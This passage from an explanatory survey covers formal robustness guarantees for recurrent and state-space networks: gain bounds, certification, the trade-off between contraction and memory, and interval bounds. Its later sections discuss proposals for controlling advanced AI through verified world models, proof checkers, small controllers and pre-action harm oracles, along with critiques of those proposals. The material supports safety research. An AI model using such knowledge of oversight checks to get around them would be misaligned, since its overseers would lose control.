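Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste in *LipSSM* by passing information about each layer's limit to the next. They compared their model with a convolutional network that has a similar guarantee but sees only a short stretch of the input. The task was to imitate a system that multiplies its state by α at each step and therefore has a gain of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, their model's error was 0.003 and the convolutional network's was at least 0.43, but their model took about 100 minutes to train instead of 10. Both models had two layers and at most a few hundred parameters.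 Barbara and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested state-space models with guaranteed gain limits at scale.

### Certifying the gain of a trained network

A developer can also compute an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant after training. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) unrolls the network and uses the fact that the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1. If a unit's input rises by d, its output therefore rises by between 0 and d. This gives an inequality for every unit at every step. A solver then looks for the weighted combination of these inequalities that proves the smallest upper bound.

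The method was tested on 100 networks that predict water levels in three connected tanks, for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. At one step, the certified limit was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a targeted search found. On long sequences, the gap levelled off at about 30%, probably because training had forced the recurrent matrix to be contractive, meaning that it shrinks distances. Testing ten million random input pairs gave much lower estimates than the targeted search, so random tests would have made the networks look safer than they were.

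The certificate also covers errors in the starting state. These errors matter most on short sequences, where they have little time to fade, so they are important for controllers that restart often. The method still needs a separate calculation for each sequence length.

### A contracting state has to forget

Suppose two texts leave a model in different states and then continue identically. If the model is a contraction with q = 0.99, less than 0.005% of the difference between the states remains after 1,000 more tokens. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a model's memory length and its sensitivity to disturbances both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − q).

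Contraction makes a recurrent model gradually forget its earlier states, which is sometimes useful. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) uses it to erase an arbitrary first guess about a physical system, while new measurements keep supplying the information the model needs. The same forgetting can be a problem for a language model, which may have to retain a name that appears only once.

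*The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) calculates how much contraction a forecasting model must give up to have long memory. Suppose the relevance of an observation j steps back falls like 1/j², which is much slower than qʲ. To cut the excess forecasting error by a factor of 1,000, the model's margin of contraction, roughly 1 − q, has to shrink about tenfold, apart from a logarithmic factor, which makes the limit on its sensitivity about ten times looser. The number of stored values is a much smaller problem, because in linear models it needs to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the desired accuracy. If relevance falls geometrically, a contracting model can fit it almost perfectly.

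Capping how slowly a state can fade creates the same conflict. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* reports that small models with a 512-token cap retained no detectable evidence of a document after 4,096 tokens.

To store a bit indefinitely despite small disturbances, a model needs at least two stable states. One example is

v → tanh(2v + x)

where v lies between −1 and 1. An input of 4 stores a 1 by moving v above 0.96, and an input of −4 stores a 0 by moving it below −0.96. If later inputs stay between −0.1 and 0.1, a value of at least 0.8 stays above 0.9, because tanh(1.5) is about 0.905. The condition v ≥ 0.8 is therefore an inductive invariant for these inputs, and so is v ≤ −0.8.

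Within each of the two ranges, this update shrinks distances to less than 37% of their previous size at every step. It is not a contraction overall, because the two stored values never approach each other. A verifier can treat the stored bit as two cases and use contraction in each. Ten bits may require 1,024 cases and forty about a trillion, so a practical design might keep a few bits permanently and let everything else fade.

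### Updates that can track a changing state

Some tasks require a model to update what it remembers, such as tracking which of three cups hides a ball. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that linear recurrent models with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues can't even determine whether a symbol has occurred an odd or even number of times. A model with a negative eigenvalue can do this by starting with 1 and multiplying by −1 at each occurrence, so the result is negative only when the count is odd.

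How tight interval bounds stay depends on the type of update. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* analyses when they are exact over time, meaning that repeated steps add no looseness beyond that from bounding each step's multipliers and inputs.

| Update | Example of use | Interval bounds over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, positive multipliers | Fading averages | Exact |
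| Diagonal, multipliers of either sign | Odd or even counts | Exact |
| Rotation of two numbers | Position in a cycle of three | Can grow without limit |
| Full matrix without negative entries | Moving items between places | Exact |
| Full matrix with mixed signs | General linear mixing | Can grow without limit |

A model can count in cycles of three by rotating its state by 120 degrees at each step. The rotation leaves all distances unchanged, but interval bounds grow by a factor of 1.37 per step because each rotated box has to be enclosed in a larger upright one. An initial uncertainty of 0.01 therefore gives a bound above 5 after 20 steps. Discs avoid this growth because a rotated disc is still a disc of the same size. For multipliers that don't depend on the input, discs overestimate the radius by a factor of at most π/2, however long the sequence. If the angle depends on an uncertain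 token, no fixed factor limits the overestimate.

Intervals can still work when a model does richer tracking. A model can count in cycles of three by storing three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0, and moving each to the next place at every step. The matrix for this has no negative entries, so the intervals computed for it are exact. This method needs more memory, since a cycle of 1,000 takes 1,000 numbers instead of two.

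Exact intervals can still be too coarse. If a stored number is either −1 or 1, the smallest interval that contains both also contains 0, so the verifier may have to check the two cases separately. Interval bounds can also stay wide in gated networks. The same paper constructs a contracting two-unit LSTM whose interval bounds settle at a width of at least 0.94, however small the permitted input changes are.

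### Guarantees that avoid the large network

None of these methods is close to working on a large language model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes to obtain quantitative guarantees for advanced AI from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

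A large model could write a program together with a proof that the program is correct, and a small, trusted checker could examine the proof. Nobody would have to prove anything about the model itself or trust it, just as nobody has to trust a language model that proposes invariants.

For tasks that need continuous action, a large model can design a small controller. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency adopted this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The programme aims to prove that a controller is safe for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to switch to a simpler backup if the surroundings stop matching the world model. Existing tools can verify some small controllers.

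*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action before the system takes it. The system would estimate the probability of harm under several theories of the world that fit the evidence, and block the action if that probability is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. The resulting bound on the probability of harm depends on the true theory being among the candidates and on accurate estimates of how plausible each one is.

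In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can check. This would remove the network from the final system, but so far researchers have extracted such programs only from very small networks.

### Are world models the harder problem?

Critics doubt that verification is the main obstacle. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of what it does in a human body, and nobody has such a model. Precise measurements of the starting conditions would often be missing too.

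The risk that the world model is wrong can easily exceed the risk that the proof allows. If a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall risk could be about 1%, and a better verifier would not reduce it. The specification can also be wrong, because "do no harm" is not a mathematical condition and any precise substitute may omit something important.

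Ammann (2025), one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a useful world model doesn't need to predict everything. It can be deliberately conservative and allow for every outcome within a wide range, as engineers do when they design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect. She adds that the specification can cover one application instead of all human values.

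This reply is convincing for electricity grids, computer chips and much software, where people already write usable models and specifications. It is much weaker for an assistant that talks to millions of people. A cautious model of human behaviour would have to allow almost any reaction to a message, so the verifier could approve hardly any messages. The proposals could therefore make some powerful uses of AI much safer without guaranteeing the safety of general-purpose agents.

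The table shows how far each approach depends on the architecture of the large model.

| Approach | What someone has to verify | Does the large model's architecture matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the large model | Its weights and every form of recurrence | Yes |
| Extracting a program | The program | Only for the extraction |
| Small controller | The controller and its surroundings | No, but the controller's does |
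| Output with a proof | The output | No |
| Risk estimate before each action | The estimates and the range of theories | No, but the estimator's may |

A large model that only proposes controllers can loop without limit. Recurrence in the controller itself must be limited, but the controller may still need a memory, for example to estimate speed from successive positions. That memory can be small, and old measurements soon lose their value, so requiring contraction discards little useful information.
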